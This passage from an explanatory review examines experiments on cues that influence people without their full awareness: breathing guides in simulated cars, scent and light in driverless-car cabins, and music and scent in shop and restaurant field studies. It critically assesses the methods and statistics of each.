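Asking sooner creates a different problem, because someone who has just answered a question about her voice will listen to it more carefully. *Isolating Neural Signatures of Conscious Speech Perception* warns that making people report what they perceive on every trial can add mental processes that perception does not need. That experiment used sine-wave speech, a whistling sound that many listeners recognise as speech only after being told what it is. A leading question can similarly make people notice a faint cue they would otherwise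 have missed.

Goupil and colleagues asked participants general questions first, then more specific ones. They placed each answer on a six-point scale, from "my voice was absolutely fine" to saying that the researchers had altered it on purpose. The person scoring the answers did not know whether the altered voice had affected that participant. The researchers still had to decide which answers showed awareness. Eight people said their voice had sounded strange but blamed the headphones, and the researchers counted them as unaware. Counting them as aware would raise the detection rate from 35% to 52%.

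Some people also report cues that were never there, perhaps because they think a psychologist must be up to something. Researchers can allow for this by mixing in trials without the cue and comparing how often people say they noticed it. If $H$ is the share of "yes" answers when the cue is present and $F$ the share when it is absent, a standard measure of sensitivity is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts each share into a position on a normal curve. This $d'$ is not the $d$ used for effect sizes. If 40% of answers are "yes" with the cue and 38% without it, $d'$ is about 0.05, so people can barely tell the difference. If only 10% are "yes" without it, $d'$ is about 1.03 and they clearly can, although the 40% is the same.

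Removing everyone who says they noticed can still leave people who did. If 30 people out of 100 notice a cue and later questions identify 20 of them, the supposedly unaware group has 80 members, 10 of whom noticed. In the breathing experiment, people who guessed the purpose might have breathed in time with the music to be helpful, which would make an unconscious effect look larger than it was. Leslie and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether anyone had suspected the purpose. In Goupil and colleagues' experiment, including people who noticed would probably make the effect look smaller, because the altered voice affected them less.

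### Missing the cue or missing the point

"Unnoticed" means something different in each of these experiments.

| Experiment | What people could perceive | What they may not have known |
|---|---|---|
| BrightBeat | A faint pulse in sound or brightness | That it was slowing their breathing |
| Breath-driven music | Clearly audible music | That its purpose was to slow their breathing |
| EmotionCheck | Taps on the wrist | That the taps were not their pulse |
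| Altered voice | Their own voice | That software had changed it |

The altered-voice experiment was the only one in which researchers hid the cue and then checked whether people had noticed it. MIT Media Lab said the breath-driven music was meant to "subliminally encourage" calm breathing in workplaces and hospitals. But "subliminal" normally describes something too faint or brief to perceive, and these listeners could hear the music. The researchers told them its true purpose only afterwards.

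A law or company policy that banned only imperceptible cues would therefore miss most of these methods. Customers in the shop that uses music to sell are in much the same position as the people listening for the buzzer. They hear the music and have no reason to suspect what it is for, but unlike the people in the experiment, nobody tells them afterwards.

### How strong the effects are and how long they last

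Slower breathing is the best-supported effect, because researchers using sound, light, vibration and air have all produced it. It is less certain that people's breathing slows without their awareness, and the evidence that slower breathing makes them calmer is mixed. Gemicioglu and colleagues' review of earlier breathing guides found that people at desks followed the guides only about 30% of the time, and that slower breathing did not always reduce stress.

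More than one experiment supports the effect of an altered voice on mood, but the effect is modest and may depend on the emotion. EmotionCheck's result is plausible but has less evidence behind it. Later researchers have mostly changed the cue, the task or the instructions instead of repeating an experiment exactly, so when results differ it is hard to say why.

Almost all of this evidence covers effects measured over minutes. Leslie and colleagues measured breathing while each seven-minute piece was playing. Goupil and colleagues' speakers spent an average of 79 seconds on a scenario and rated it immediately afterwards. Ghandeharioun and Picard described BrightBeat's influence on breathing as lasting, but a trial of people doing work tasks can't establish that it would persist through months of daily use.

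People might stop responding to a rhythm they hear every day, or learn to relax as soon as it starts. They would also have many more chances to notice it. A commuter who spends an hour a day in a car that plays calming music would hear more of it in a week than Leslie and colleagues' volunteers heard in the whole experiment.

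## Experiments with car cabins that adjust breathing, light and scent

A driver has less attention to spare than somebody at a desk, so cues meant to calm her may distract her from the road if she has to listen for them. If the cues are too faint, they may do nothing. Two studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested this with simulated cars that measured people's breathing and responded to it. Other researchers have tried scent, light and music on angry drivers or on passengers in simulated driverless cars, mostly with cues that did not adapt to the person's state.

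### An obvious guide and a subtle one

Zepf, El Haouij and colleagues (2020), in *Studying Personalized Just-in-time Auditory Breathing Guides and Potential Safety Implications*, built a closed loop around breathing. A chest strap measured how fast the driver was breathing while a speaker played steady white noise. Before the main drives, the system measured her breathing at rest and set a goal 20% above it, up to a ceiling of 15 breaths a minute. If $r$ is the resting rate, the goal is

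$$g = \min(1.2\,r,\ 15).$$

Someone who takes 12 breaths a minute at rest therefore has a goal of 14.4. For someone who takes 14, the calculation would give 16.8, so the goal is capped at 15. The system switched on a sound guide whenever the driver breathed faster than her goal, and switched it off once her breathing had slowed.

The researchers compared two breathing guides. The obvious one played an F major chord for breathing in and a longer C major chord for breathing out. Before the main drives, a recording explained it to the drivers, and they practised with it for three breaths. The subtle guide, which borrowed an idea from BrightBeat, made the white noise swell and fade between 30% and 100% of its normal volume. The researchers did not tell the drivers about it.

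Each person drove through a simulated city for five minutes with each guide and five minutes with plain noise, in random order. The researchers then asked participants whether they had noticed a guide during each drive. The results cover 24 people, because two others never breathed fast enough to trigger either guide.

| Drive | Perceived a guide | Unsure | Time below the goal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
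| Plain noise | 3 | 3 | 15% |
| Subtle guide | 4 | 2 | 12% |
| Obvious guide | 21 | 1 | 63% |

The obvious guide clearly slowed people's breathing. The subtle one had no detectable effect, and 18 of the 24 drivers did not perceive it. The other six thought they had perceived it or were unsure, but six drivers also gave those answers about the plain noise. If "unsure" counts as a yes, the sensitivity measure $d'$ is zero, which means drivers could not tell the subtle guide from plain noise.

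The six who reported the subtle guide tended to breathe more slowly and crash more than the others. Zepf and colleagues took this as a sign that even a faint guide demands attention from people who perceive it. But there were so many false reports about the plain noise that some of the six were probably guessing.

Drivers had more crashes and broke the speed limit more often with the obvious guide than with the subtle guide or plain noise. The crash result is only just statistically significant, and ten of the 24 drivers never crashed on any of the three drives. The increase in speeding and the drivers' comments make it more believable. Seven drivers found the guide hard to follow on demanding roads, and one compared the distraction to a phone call.

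Slower breathing did not make people noticeably calmer either. Their skin conductance and their ratings of stress, focus and pleasantness did not differ significantly between the drives. Drivers with no more than five years' experience, for whom an extra task is most dangerous, found the obvious guide more stressful than the subtle one.

BrightBeat's swelling noise had worked in an office, where people spent 40 to 50 minutes reading articles and answering easy questions. Five minutes in city traffic may be too short for such a rhythm to work, or the driving may be too demanding.

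### Explaining the cue before the drive

Lee, Elhaouij and Picard (2021), in *AmbientBreath*, looked for a cue that drivers would follow without being distracted. Lee also worked for the carmaker Hyundai, and the team chose cues that an ordinary car could produce with its speakers, fans and lights. The white noise swelled and faded as before, either alone or in time with two dashboard fans that blew harder and softer or a strip of light that brightened and dimmed. The rhythm matched the driver's resting breathing rate, and the system again switched it on when she breathed more than 20% faster than that.

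In the first experiment, 23 people drove with plain noise and with each of the three cues, without any explanation. None of the cues significantly slowed their breathing, although they were on most of the time. With the sound cue alone, drivers also committed more infractions, such as speeding or drifting out of lane, than with plain noise. This suggests that a subtle cue may not be safe, but the increase disappeared when the same sound came with wind or light. That is hard to explain, so the increase may have been due to chance.

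A follow-up experiment with 31 people added an explanation of how to use the cues. Each person first tried the three cues and picked one. In random order, they then drove with and without it, and rode with and without it in a car that seemed to drive itself. Afterwards, the researchers told them to breathe in as the cue faded and out as it grew. People practised for three breaths and then drove once more.

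Before the explanation, the cue made no significant difference to how people breathed while driving. Afterwards, they breathed more slowly and spent much longer below their target breathing rate. Their skin conductance was also lower, which suggests lower arousal. Nobody crashed, and people did not report a significantly higher workload or worse focus.

The instructions and practice may have contributed more to the difference than the disclosure of the cue's purpose. The paper describes the purpose as withheld until the last drive, but when people chose a cue, they heard a recording that called the options "designed to calm your breathing". They had lacked guidance on how to follow the cue. One driver had assumed that she should breathe in as the signal grew, the opposite of what the researchers intended.

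The order of the drives is a more serious problem. The explained drive always came last, because people could not unlearn the explanation. By then they had driven the same route several times and may have been more relaxed and skilful. Lee and colleagues let people practise as much as they liked beforehand and corrected the skin conductance readings for drift, but neither step removes the problem entirely. Giving half the drivers a final drive without an explanation would have been a better test.

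The order of the drives probably doesn't fully explain the slower breathing, because Zepf and colleagues randomised the order of their drives and their explained guide also slowed breathing. The safety result has no such support. Practice on a familiar route should make people drive better, which could have hidden any harm from the cue. Even without that problem, zero crashes in 31 short drives is statistically compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 9% per drive.

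The experiment also tested the effect of letting people choose their cue. Sixteen picked sound with wind, 12 picked sound alone and only three picked sound with light, which most people thought would distract them. Some liked the wind because it was refreshing, and others because the sound alone was faint or made them sleepy. Having a choice did not make them breathe more slowly before the explanation.

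People who chose their cue rated the drives as more pleasant than people in the first experiment had. But Lee and colleagues did not randomly assign people to have a choice or not, and the experiments differed in other ways. For example, the people who chose had also heard a demonstration of each cue and spent some of their time being driven. Offering a choice is still sensible, since it costs the carmaker little and some drivers said they liked being asked.

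### Noticing a cue without being distracted

The two MIT studies suggest a conflict between effectiveness and safety. Drivers did not respond to subtle, unexplained cues, and they had more crashes with an obvious guide. An explanation before the drive could help resolve this conflict, but it is not enough alone. Zepf and colleagues explained their obvious guide and let people practise with it, and crashes still increased.

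AmbientBreath combined an explanation with a cue that many drivers said they could ignore when they needed to concentrate. Three found following it so distracting that they gave up. A pair of loud chords is harder to ignore. It therefore seems best to explain a cue thoroughly while the car is parked and keep it faint on the road.

Other research offers some evidence that a noticeable cue can be safe. Lee and colleagues describe a simulator study by Pablo Paredes and others in which drivers slowed their breathing in response to spoken instructions or seat vibrations while continuing to drive safely. One theory is that two tasks interfere less when they use different senses. Because driving relies mostly on sight, a vibrating seat may be a better cue than a pulsing light.

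Running the guide only while the car is stationary could also help, because following it would then interfere least with driving. After the explanation, people breathed more slowly just after a traffic light than on straight roads. The researchers averaged breathing over 30 seconds, so the measurement after a light probably includes some of the wait at the red light.

Explaining the cue also changes the kind of influence involved. A driver who has learned to breathe in time with the fans is doing a breathing exercise prompted by the car. This hardly seems like manipulation, since she knows what the cue is for and can ignore it. One person in the AmbientBreath study found the prompts informative because she could tell from them when she was stressed.

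The explanation a carmaker must give to get valid consent may therefore also be what makes the breathing cue work. Someone who borrows the car without hearing the explanation would probably get little benefit from the cue, so it might as well be off. But nobody has tested how long the effect of the training lasts. An owner who practised for three breaths when she bought the car may have forgotten the technique a year later.

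### Scent, light and music for angry drivers

The calming car is meant for angry drivers, but the MIT studies did not involve deliberately angering participants. Several experiments have come closer to testing that use, with cues that need no training.

Scent has produced some of the most promising results. In *Aroma of the essential oil of peppermint reduces aggressive driving behaviour*, Moss, Turner and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 50 people to drive in virtual reality with or without the smell of peppermint. Those who smelled it drove less aggressively. According to PsyPost's *Peppermint aroma reduces aggressive driving study finds*, aggressive behaviour included tailgating, ignoring stop signs, braking for no reason and making negative comments about other drivers. The measure therefore combines behaviour that makes the road less safe, such as tailgating, with comments that might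 only make the journey less pleasant.

Moss told PsyPost that the effect of aromas on behaviour is "not particularly large", and that it was unclear how long the effect might last or how much scent a driver would need. These gaps matter for a product people might use every day.

In *CARoma therapy* (2020), Dmitrenko, Maggioni and colleagues deliberately made drivers angry to test the effects of rose, peppermint and civet, a musky animal scent. They first ran three preliminary studies to select the scents and to find pictures and road events that would provoke people. They concluded that pleasant scents led to safer driving and better mood.

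If peppermint does help angry drivers, it may do so without lowering their arousal. In the driverless-car experiment by Chen and colleagues, mint made people feel better but also raised their arousal by about one point on a nine-point scale compared with no scent. Lavender, despite its reputation as relaxing, raised it almost as much. A car programmed to use lower arousal as its measure of success could therefore reject a scent that improved the driver's mood and made her less aggressive.

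The evidence for coloured light is weaker. In *Detecting and Influencing Driver Emotions using Psycho-physiological Sensors and Ambient Light*, Hassib, Braun and colleagues tested it on 12 people in a stationary BMW facing a projected road. They first showed participants music videos chosen to make them feel low, which produced something closer to sadness than anger. Participants then drove on a simulated busy motorway where other drivers did annoying things, with blue, orange or no added light on the dashboard.

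Both colours improved lane keeping. Hassib and colleagues attributed this to the blue light calming drivers and the orange light warning them. That is possible, but the colours were chosen for opposite effects, so the improvement may have had little to do with emotion. Any light on the dashboard might have made the drivers more alert, or they might have kept to their lane better because they knew the researchers were testing the light.

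The study also shows how difficult it would be to make a cabin respond automatically to a driver's mood. Using data from a brainwave headband and a heart-rate strap, the software correctly classified valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the driver felt) about 79% of the time and arousal (how calm or excited) 69%. It needed training data from each driver to do this, and few people would wear a headband to drive to work.

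Music has produced more contradictory results. Braun and colleagues review simulator studies in which angry drivers drove more aggressively with music they had chosen themselves than with no music. The music also sped up their reactions to about the level of drivers who were not angry, but made no significant difference to how they said they felt. Favourite songs may help an angry driver brake in time but also encourage her to drive too close to the car in front.

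The review also warns that music meant to change someone's mood might provoke resistance. A driver who realises that her car has put on a soothing song because it has classified her as angry could easily become angrier. This risk, like the risk of distraction, might lead designers to prefer cues that drivers don't notice.

But openness doesn't always provoke resistance. *Improving driver emotions with affective strategies* reports an experiment on 60 people in a BMW simulator. Half of them recalled something that had made them angry, and the other half something that had made them sad. The researchers compared coloured light, an on-screen emoticon showing the driver's mood, a voice assistant that offered to play the radio, and an "empathic" assistant that asked whether the driver was all right before suggesting music.

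The empathic assistant improved people's mood the most and received the best ratings, although the researchers had expected people to prefer subtle cues because they would seem less patronising. Some participants resented the idea of a car looking after them in this way. They all worked for BMW, so they may have been unusually receptive to car technology. Still, the assistant was the most obvious attempt to change their mood, so its popularity undermines the claim that such systems have to work unnoticed.

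### When nobody has to drive

Passengers have attention to spare, so distraction matters less, but subtle cues may also affect them more. In the AmbientBreath study, people took simulated self-driving trips in which a hidden researcher controlled the car. They breathed more slowly with their chosen cue than without it, even though they had not yet learned to follow it. The same cue had made no significant difference when they were driving.

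Even with plain noise, people breathed more slowly, felt less stressed and reported a lower workload when they were driven than when they drove. The cue slowed their breathing further. Earlier failures with drivers are therefore not much of a safeguard for passengers in the reassuring taxi, because an ambient cue that barely affects a busy driver may still work on someone in the back seat.

An experiment from 2025, partly funded by Ford, used many more cues at once. Twenty-six people sat in a parked Lincoln and watched a dull video of a road at night. After 15 minutes, the car gave them eight minutes of blue light, energetic music, scent, cool air and a vibrating seat. They reported feeling more alert and in a better mood, while their heart rate fell. Once the cues stopped, these measures returned to roughly their starting levels.

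The researchers called this state relaxed alertness. A simpler explanation is that almost any change would be a relief after 15 minutes of that video. The experiment had no comparison group that kept watching without the cues, and because it used five cues at once, nobody can tell which mattered. It does suggest that the effect is temporary, so a car would have to keep stimulating a passenger to keep her alert.

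### Light, scent and trust in a driverless car

Chen and colleagues separated the effects of light and scent more carefully. Their 24 participants sat in a real car seat and wore virtual-reality headsets that showed the inside of a self-driving Tesla. Each person experienced nine conditions, which combined blue, orange or no coloured light with mint, lavender or no scent. Each condition lasted 95 seconds according to the paper's account of the procedure, but 75 according to its discussion. Participants then rated the cabin, the journey and their trust in the driving system.

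Compared with a plain cabin, blue light alone raised ratings of the journey by 1.3 points out of 7, and mint scent alone raised them by 1.5. The two together were no better than mint alone, so an operator would gain little from adding more cues once the cabin was pleasant enough.

The results for trust are less clear. The table shows how average trust in each condition differed from trust in the plain cabin, again on a seven-point scale.

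| Light | No scent | Mint | Lavender |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coloured light | 0 | +0.44 | +0.29 |
| Blue | +0.63 | +0.67 | +0.42 |
| Orange | −0.67 | +0.40 | +0.10 |

In a statistical model that combined all the ratings, blue light and mint were both associated with higher trust. But when Chen and colleagues compared the conditions directly, neither blue light alone nor mint alone was significantly better than the plain cabin. The clear differences all involved orange light. Without scent, people trusted the car about 1.3 points less under orange light than under blue, and adding mint to the orange cabin raised trust by about one point.

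Scent may therefore do more to repair damaged trust than to increase trust from a normal level. In this experiment, the colour of the light had damaged it.

### What "66.5% of variance" means

In the paper, people's perception of the cabin's atmosphere accounted for 66.5% of the variance in how they rated the journey. This figure does not measure the effect of the cues, so it does not show that light and scent determined two-thirds of the experience.

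Variance measures how much ratings differ from one another. After each condition, people rated whether the atmosphere was pleasant, comfortable and appealing, and whether the "overall travel experience in this cabin environment" was satisfying. The 66.5% describes how well a statistical model could predict the travel rating, mainly from the atmosphere ratings. The same people answered these very similar questions within a few minutes, so their answers would probably agree closely whether or not the cabin adjustments worked.

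The effects of the cues themselves were smaller. By Chen and colleagues' measure, scent accounted for about 22% of the variation in journey ratings and light for about 13%, though the result for light narrowly missed statistical significance. Both figures overstate the cues' share because the measure leaves out variation from several other sources, including lasting differences between people.

The discussion gives a similar figure, 67.1%, for the share of variance in trust explained by the atmosphere, but the detailed results of the same model give 38% for all its predictors of trust combined. Both figures describe links between ratings. Someone who felt slightly sick during one condition might have given lower ratings to the atmosphere, the journey and the driving system alike.

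### Trust that comes from scent

Trust is useful to a passenger when it rises and falls with how safely the car drives. Suppose a taxi passenger would press the stop button if her trust fell below 4 out of 7, and an erratic lane change has just lowered it to 3.5. A scent that raised trust by one point, as mint did under orange light, would bring it to 4.5, and she would stay in the taxi even though it was driving no better.

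The experiment does not show that this would happen, because the researchers did not vary how well the car drove and participants had no stop button. People might ignore a pleasant smell as soon as the car did something alarming. To find out, researchers would need to test good and bad driving, each with and without scent, and see whether people were slower to object to the bad driving when the cabin smelled nice.

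A scent could help a needlessly nervous passenger trust a safe taxi more, but it could also raise the trust of a passenger who was already too trusting.

Chen and colleagues present cabin design as a "trust-building strategy" for AI systems whose competence people cannot easily judge. One participant they interviewed said that blue light "feels technological and competent", and another began to doubt the technology when the light and scent seemed mismatched. These comments suggest that passengers who have no better evidence may judge the company's other work by the cabin. But the people who choose a taxi's scent probably don't write its braking software, so the cabin is weak evidence of how well the taxi drives. A restaurant's dining room is better evidence of how clean its kitchen is, since the same staff may clean both.

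One participant pointed out that people can choose not to look at a light, but "with scent, there's no way to avoid it". Eleven of the 24 participants said they wanted to be able to adjust the cabin to their own taste. But even a scent they had chosen might make them trust the driving too much.

In this experiment, a researcher held a jar about four centimetres from each person's nose for five seconds at a time, so people could hardly have missed the scent. If scent can affect trust even when people notice it, a sign saying only that the taxi is scented may not protect passengers.

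## Field experiments in shops and restaurants

Shops can measure what customers do, because tills record every sale, whereas passengers in a simulated taxi can only report how much they trust it. In a field experiment, researchers change the music or scent in a working shop or restaurant and compare the results, usually without telling customers. These experiments are the best evidence on using music and scent to sell, although none of them adjusted the music to customers' moods.

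### Slow music in a supermarket and a restaurant

The marketing researcher Ronald Milliman ran the two best-known experiments. In 1982 he reported on a supermarket that had played slow music, fast music or none. According to the podcast Skeptoid, the experiment lasted nine weeks, and the shop changed the music only between days. With slow music, customers moved through the shop more slowly and sales were higher. The blog Meridian Chapters gives average daily sales of $16,740 with slow music, 38% more than the $12,112 with fast music.

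The usual explanation is that slower shoppers see more goods, but supermarket customers can also buy things earlier than they otherwise would. Someone who buys extra coffee on a slow-music day may skip it on her next visit, when the music is fast. Slow music would then appear to increase sales even if she bought no more coffee over the month.

Milliman's 1986 experiment took place in an upmarket restaurant on Fridays and Saturdays over eight weeks. *Background Music in Retail* (Krywuczky, Verlegh and Kocaman, 2025) puts the number of customers at 1,382. Diners stayed longer and spent more on alcohol when the music was slow. A blog post by the vendor Backbar, *9 Ways Background Music Can Influence Your Restaurant's Customers*, puts bar spending at $30.47 with slow music and $21.62 with fast music.

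Malcman, Azar and colleagues point out in *How Does Background Music Affect Dining Duration, Tips and Bill Amounts* (2024) that Milliman ignored how many people sat at each table. They ran a similar experiment in an Italian restaurant in Tel Aviv and recorded only tables of one or two adults. They randomly assigned days to slow music (72 beats per minute or fewer), fast music (94 or more) or the restaurant's usual mix. One of the researchers watched from a side table.

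Diners stayed for 80 minutes on average with slow music, 69 with the usual mix and 57 with fast music, but their bills did not differ. Tips were higher with fast music than with the usual mix, after the researchers allowed for the size of the bill and other differences. The waiters heard the music too, so fast songs may have led them to clear the plates and bring the bill sooner. Nobody questioned the diners, so it is unknown whether they noticed the tempo or felt hurried.

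Other researchers found no effect of tempo. Herrington and Capella (1996), in *Effects of music in service environments*, studied 140 supermarket shoppers and found that neither tempo nor volume made an observable difference. Shoppers who liked the music stayed longer and spent more, but enjoying a long shopping trip may also make people like the music more. Sullivan (2002), in *The impact of pitch, volume and tempo on the atmospheric effects*, tested 10 groups of restaurant customers and found that only volume had a significant effect.

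### Counting days instead of customers

The restaurant in Milliman's study served 1,382 people, but the music changed only from one evening to another, so everybody there on a particular Friday heard the same songs. They also shared the same weather, waiters and local events. If a slow-music evening fell just after payday, all the diners might spend more, and a researcher could easily attribute the extra spending to the music.

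A standard correction allows for this. Suppose there are $N$ customers in total and $m$ on each day, and that $\rho$ is the share of the variation in spending that comes from differences between days. The customers then provide about as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

An experiment might observe 500 customers a day for 20 days. If only 2% of the variation comes from differences between days, the 10,000 customers provide about as much information as 911 independent ones. Doubling the number of customers per day would raise this to only about 953, whereas doubling the number of days would raise it to about 1,821. A researcher who treats all 10,000 customers as independent will therefore often mistake a few good days for an effect of the music.

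The Tel Aviv researchers randomised the music by day but analysed each table as a separate observation. Their result for time would probably still be significant after correcting for this. If the 282 tables came from 28 evenings and a tenth of the variation lay between evenings, the test statistic for slow against fast music would fall from 7.8 to about 5.7, which is still above the threshold of about 2 that researchers usually use for significance.

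*It is all in the mix* (Knoferle, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2011) describes a test of four playlists in three Swiss department stores. The playlists covered each combination of slow or fast tempo and major or minor key. Slow music raised sales only when it was in a minor key, which listeners usually hear as sadder.

Knoferle and colleagues recorded hourly sales at 60 checkouts, which gave them thousands of figures. But all three stores played the same playlist at the same time, and the experiment lasted 12 days, so each playlist was tested on only three days. The researchers also adjusted for the week, the day of the week and the weather. Even without the weather adjustment, their model used nine numbers to describe 12 days, which left little information to distinguish an effect of the music from an unusually busy Saturday.

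Randomising whole stores is one way to get more independent observations. Krywuczky and colleagues did this with all 140 Dutch shops of a beauty chain, in what they describe as the largest field experiment on music tempo. For six weeks in 2024, half of the shops played slow music and half played fast music. The researchers first balanced the two groups by type of shop and sales in the same weeks of the previous year.

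| Experiment | Headline size | What the music varied across | Slow music compared with fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliman, supermarket | Nine weeks of sales | At most 63 days | Sales 38% higher |
| Milliman, restaurant | 1,382 customers | About 16 evenings | More spent on alcohol |
| Knoferle and colleagues | Hourly sales at 60 checkouts | 12 days | Higher sales in minor keys only |
| Malcman and colleagues | 282 tables | Days over several months | Longer stays, same bills |
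| Krywuczky and colleagues | 140 shops | 140 shops | No detectable difference in total sales |

A rough calculation from the Dutch figures rules out a rise close to Milliman's 38%, but not one of several percent. The Dutch chain sells cosmetics and Milliman's shop sold groceries, so both results could be correct. But the Dutch result is much less likely than Milliman's to be due to a few unusual days.

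Krywuczky and colleagues did find that slow music increased sales to members of the chain's loyalty scheme. They suggest that members browse more, or associate the shop more closely with its atmosphere. The finding needs confirmation because total sales did not rise. The measure, Member Sales Participation, was higher in the types of shop with lower turnover, so it may be a share of sales rather than an amount. If so, it could have risen because other customers bought less.

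### French music and German wine

Music can also change which product people buy. Areni and Kim (1993), in *The influence of background music on shopping behavior*, alternated between classical and Top-Forty music in an American wine shop over two months. Customers spent more with classical music because they chose more expensive wine, not more of it. The researchers suggested that music persuades people better when it fits what they are buying.

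*The influence of in-store music on wine selections* (North, Hargreaves and McKendrick, 1999) reports a better-known experiment, in which the researchers played stereotypically French and German music on alternate days from a wine display in an English supermarket. The display held four French and four German wines, matched for price and dryness and marked with national flags. After a week the researchers swapped the bottles' positions. Two researchers posed as shoppers and noted what people chose, according to The Decision Lab's *How in-store music increased French wine sales by 330%*.

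The Los Angeles Times' *Background Music Influences Buying Decisions, Study Finds* reports that shoppers bought 40 bottles of French wine and 8 of German on days with French music, and 12 of French and 22 of German on days with German music. The Decision Lab's figure of 330% for the increase in French wine sales is wrong, because 40 is about 3.3 times 12, which is an increase of 233%.

The researchers then asked buyers to fill in a questionnaire, and 44 people, about half of all buyers, did so. Only six of them thought the music had influenced their choice, according to *Chardonnay Chauvinism* in the New York Times (Browne, 1997).

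The sales figures suggest that the music influenced more than six out of 44 people (14%). French wine made up 83% of the bottles sold on French-music days and 35% on German-music days. If similar people came on both kinds of day, and French music put nobody off French wine, about half of the bottles would have come from the other country with different music.

This is some of the best evidence that shoppers can fail to notice an effect. The music came from the display itself, so the cue was not hidden. A buyer who told the researchers she wanted a French wine may have been truthful without knowing what had given her the idea.

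The experiment was small. It lasted two weeks, and the two kinds of music alternated by day rather than in random order, so each had about seven days. With only 82 bottles in total, one customer buying for a party could have noticeably changed the result. The wines also cost about the same, and many buyers may not have cared which country theirs came from. Music that can influence such a choice may not persuade anybody to buy wine who had not planned to.

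### Tired shoppers on weekdays

*Understanding How Music Influences Shopping on Weekdays and Weekends* (2022), by Carl-Philip Ahlbom of the University of Bath and colleagues, combines earlier results with new experiments. In the largest experiment, described in Kanebridge News' *Shopping During the Week?*, three Stockholm supermarkets switched between popular songs, elevator music and silence for three weeks, serving about 150,000 customers.

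Music raised spending in supermarkets by more than 10% from Monday to Thursday but made no significant difference at weekends, according to the University of Bath's *In-store music makes supermarket shoppers spend more* (2023). Neither the style of music nor the time of day mattered. Supermarket News reports that the retailers had expected music to work better at weekends.

The experiment was less precise than its 150,000 customers suggest. Three shops over three weeks provided only 36 shop-days from Monday to Thursday, split between two kinds of music and silence. In a follow-up at one of the shops, weekday customers spent $23.31 each with music and $14.96 without. It is hard to believe that background music caused a 56% difference. Perhaps the days with music were busier or different in some other way.

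Ahlbom and colleagues think that people are mentally tired during the week, so music improves their mood more than at weekends and they decide more intuitively. To test this, they asked 600 people in the United States to imagine shopping on a weekday or at a weekend and to choose from 24 items. On imagined weekdays, those who heard music rated their feelings at 4.31 out of 7, compared with 3.96 for those in silence. The difference was not significant for imagined weekends.

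Asking people to imagine a Tuesday is a weak way to test the effect of being tired on one. The University of Bath also reports that the effect appeared among retired people and others who do not work a normal week, which is hard to explain by tiredness from work. The university suggests that the working week is so ingrained that everyone follows its rhythm. Weekend shoppers may also differ in other ways, such as by having a longer list and a family who want to go home.

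If the explanation is right, it strengthens the case against the selling shop. The University of Bath describes people examining their purchases less carefully, treating themselves to extra items and choosing more expensive versions of what they had planned to buy. A shop that wanted to reach customers when their resistance is low could use a calendar and would not need cameras.

### Music chosen to fit a brand

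Many shops now buy playlists that suppliers have matched to their brand's image. *Effects of Brand-Fit Music on Consumer Behavior* (Daunfeldt, Rudholm and Sporre, 2017) tested one in 16 restaurants of a chain in Stockholm. Revenue was 9.1% higher with songs that fitted the brand than with songs that did not.

Cansler (2017), writing for the trade site FastCasual.com, reports that sales were over 4% lower with random popular music than with silence. If this was the same music that did not fit the brand, the fitting playlist raised sales by only 4% or 5% over silence, so a restaurant that currently plays nothing should not expect a 9% gain.

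The experiment covered nearly 2 million transactions, but again in only 16 restaurants. The researchers also worked with Soundtrack Your Brand, which sells music to businesses and stands to gain from the result. That is a good reason to want an independent repeat, though not to dismiss the result. Fox News reports that the project included more than 2,100 customer surveys. From these, Daunfeldt and colleagues concluded that fitting music improved customers' emotions and that its effect seemed to be unconscious.

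A later paper, *Distraction and consumer behavior* (Daunfeldt, Poppius and Rudholm, 2019), points to familiarity as part of the explanation. Familiar songs reduced revenue by more than 4% compared with similar but unfamiliar ones. The experiment also involved 16 restaurants over five months, so the paper may be another analysis of the same data. A survey suggested that customers who recognised a song became distracted and considered fewer of the items on sale.

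Distraction therefore seems to have opposite effects in different places. Tired supermarket customers supposedly bought more because they thought less about each item, while restaurant customers bought less because a song took their minds off the menu. Both explanations are plausible, but if distraction can explain either result, it doesn't help a shop predict which one it will get. A hit that customers can sing along to may even help those who want to spend less.

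Staff may not want the music that sells best. For *Effects of employees' opportunities to influence in-store music on sales* (2019), Daunfeldt, Moradi and colleagues randomly assigned eight Filippa K fashion stores in Stockholm to two groups. Employees in one group could influence the music through an app, and sales in those stores were 6% lower on average over the 56-week experiment. Interviews showed that employees changed songs often and preferred more intense music.

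The researchers suggest that owners may want to limit employees' control. With only eight stores, one manager leaving or a rival opening next door could explain much of the difference. Even if the 6% is right, it measures only the owner's loss, and a fair comparison would also count what choosing the music is worth to the employees.

### Chocolate, clean linen and books

Scent experiments have produced less consistent results. In 2013 Lieve Doucé and colleagues reported on a Belgian bookshop that had released a chocolate scent on some of the ten days studied. Total sales were about 5% higher on those days, but the researchers did not report how uncertain their sales figures were. Newspapers and trade publications reported the finding widely.

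McGrath, Aronow and Shotwell (2016), in *Chocolate scents and product sales*, repeated the experiment for 31 days in a Canadian bookshop with a café. They tossed a coin for each day to decide whether to use the scent, and the staff did not know about the trial. After allowing for trends and the day of the week, they estimated that the scent raised daily sales by about 3 Canadian dollars, from an average of about 594. The result was compatible with anything from a fall of about 13% to a rise of about 14%.

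The trial was too small to detect a 5% rise, so it does not refute Doucé's finding. The shop averaged only 21 customers a day, so its sales fluctuated a lot. To have a good chance of detecting a rise that small, the researchers would have needed about 15 times as many days, or well over a year. The chocolate scent may also have added little to the smell of coffee and pastries. McGrath and colleagues also mention Schifferstein and Blok, who found that scents in three bookshops did not affect sales of magazines on matching or unrelated subjects.

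Both chocolate experiments checked whether customers noticed the scent. Doucé's team weakened it until none of the customers they asked mentioned it unprompted, though all recognised it as chocolate once told. McGrath and colleagues used a stronger scent. Six of the 15 customers they asked mentioned it unprompted, and all but one could smell it once asked about it. A shop can therefore choose how noticeable a scent is, and customers who don't mention it may still be able to smell it.

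*Smells in Sustainable Environments* (de Groot, 2021) reports a much larger effect from an experiment in a second-hand clothes shop in Utrecht. The shop smelled of fresh linen, of vanilla and sandalwood, or of nothing unusual. Buyers spent almost twice as much when it smelled of linen as they did in either of the other conditions. The vanilla scent was just as pleasant but did not raise spending. People worry about hygiene when they buy used clothes, so the clean smell may have reassured them.

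The experiment involved only 57 buyers, who reported their own spending. About five in six customers the researcher approached declined to take part. The shop also used each scent for weeks at a time, so the effect of a good week or a better delivery of clothes could be mistaken for the effect of a scent.

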